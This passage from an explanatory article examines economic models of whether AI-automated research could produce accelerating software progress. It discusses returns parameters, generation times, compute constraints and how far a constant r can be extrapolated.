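The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. If the productivity gain is spread evenly over those points, each point adds about 9 per cent. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by a little under half, but research effort would need to double.

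Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the rise in research effort per point may have been lower still. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI systems became much more useful. If productivity doubled over the last four of the 16 points, for example, the rise over those points was about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

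The result also depends on r. With the reported productivity gains, the condition would hold if r were about 1.8 or more, a value within the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. At an r of 0.7, the threshold would rise to 22 per cent. In a later note for METR, two of the paper's authors described the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

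This test describes one moment, so unlike Forethought's simulation, it requires no assumption about how r will change. Each of the three factors can change later. Growth spurts, in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work, are one way the loop could weaken after it crosses the threshold.

Suppose AI improves only one of two parts of the training process, and the total cost is the sum of the two parts' costs, which start out equal. Suppose also that the improving part has an r of 4 by itself (λ = 1 and β = 0.25), and that research effort is proportional to the efficiency of the whole process. The growth rate of that part's efficiency rises until the part is three times as efficient as at the start. But the growth rate of overall efficiency falls from the beginning, because the improving part makes up a shrinking share of the total cost. A company could therefore truthfully report accelerating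 progress on the part AI was improving while its overall progress slowed.

A fixed supply of chips could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and training compute, multiplied by training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A equals training compute, after which the company needs more chips to make further progress. They developed this example in response to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most algorithmic gains depend on scale. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because computing budgets were growing, in which case fixed budgets would lead researchers to look for different ones.

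### Two returns that both have to exceed one

In Tadepalli's model, better AI speeds up research by taking over more research tasks and by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already performs. Each effect has its own returns parameter, and a lasting acceleration requires both parameters to exceed one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace, while taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient means the same chips have to cover more work.

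Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and task returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In 49 per cent of the simulation runs, both exceed 1, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns are lower than task returns in 80 per cent of runs.

The efficiency figure combines four sources that disagree widely. Assuming the same growth in research staff, the estimated returns would be about 1.4 based only on a study of the falling price of running AI models, and about 0.1 based only on the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

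The model also uses a Pareto distribution, but for the length of research tasks instead of the quality of ideas. Tadepalli estimates a tail index of 1.31 from the 96 tasks in METR's test suite. Each doubling of the time horizon then lets AI take over 60 per cent of the work that humans still do. A thinner tail would have the opposite effect here from the one it has in a search for ideas, because very long tasks would be rarer and each further doubling would automate a larger share of the remaining work.

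Both returns parameters are assumed to be constant at every level of technology. This assumption matters most as A goes to infinity, and Tadepalli defines an explosion by what happens to the growth rate in that limit. If efficiency had a ceiling, as in Forethought's simulation, no run would meet the definition, even if progress accelerated for years before reaching the ceiling. The 49 per cent is therefore best read as the share of runs in which recent trends would produce an acceleration if they continued unchanged.

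### Time between generations

Even if r stays above one forever, growth may not run away as it does in the standard equation. Ord points out that the equation lets improvements feed back instantly, but in practice a company has to train and deploy one AI system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that A can become infinite at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

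With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the continuous equation reaches infinity in less than eight years. If the gains instead arrive once a year, and the first one also doubles cumulative research, K is about 5,200 times its starting value after eight years. K still grows faster with each generation, but it remains finite at every date.

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, and better algorithms can reduce training time. It is unclear how much time either can save. For Ord, the default outcome of a strong loop is therefore growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. In a forecast of the next few years, a minimum generation time could matter as much as the exact value of r.

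### How far a constant r can stretch

The best argument for treating r as a constant is that it changes slowly under many plausible tails, but the resulting error becomes large in long forecasts. In the lognormal example, r is 1.13 at the 99th draw. A forecaster who holds it there predicts that ten times as many draws will raise the frontier 13-fold, when the true figure is 10. That error is tolerable given the uncertainty in existing estimates. For a ten-thousandfold increase in draws, the forecaster predicts a 33,000-fold rise, when the true figure is about 1,500. The forecaster also expects progress to keep accelerating, although r falls below one early in that period.

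The closer r is to one, while still above it, the longer it has to stay constant to produce the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. In the standard equation with λ = 1, and with AI labour as the only input, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). For a tenfold acceleration, software would have to improve about 130-fold at an r of 1.9 but a millionfold at 1.2. If AI researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that λ is 0.6, the required improvements rise to about 3,300-fold and ten-billion-fold.

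If r is 1.9, the tenfold acceleration would therefore take about as much progress as the 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2019. If r is 1.2, it would take far more, and a small fall in r along the way would end the acceleration.

AI research has already gone through several orders of magnitude of progress at a fairly steady rate, helped by new paradigms that opened fresh pools of ideas, but the stock of chips also grew enormously over that period. Davidson and Houlden suggest that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy improvements. They compare two estimates for image recognition, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months when tracked at a fixed level of capability and every nine months when it is not. If growing hardware helped to keep r steady in the past, r may fall faster when AI systems have to search for ideas on a fixed stock of chips.
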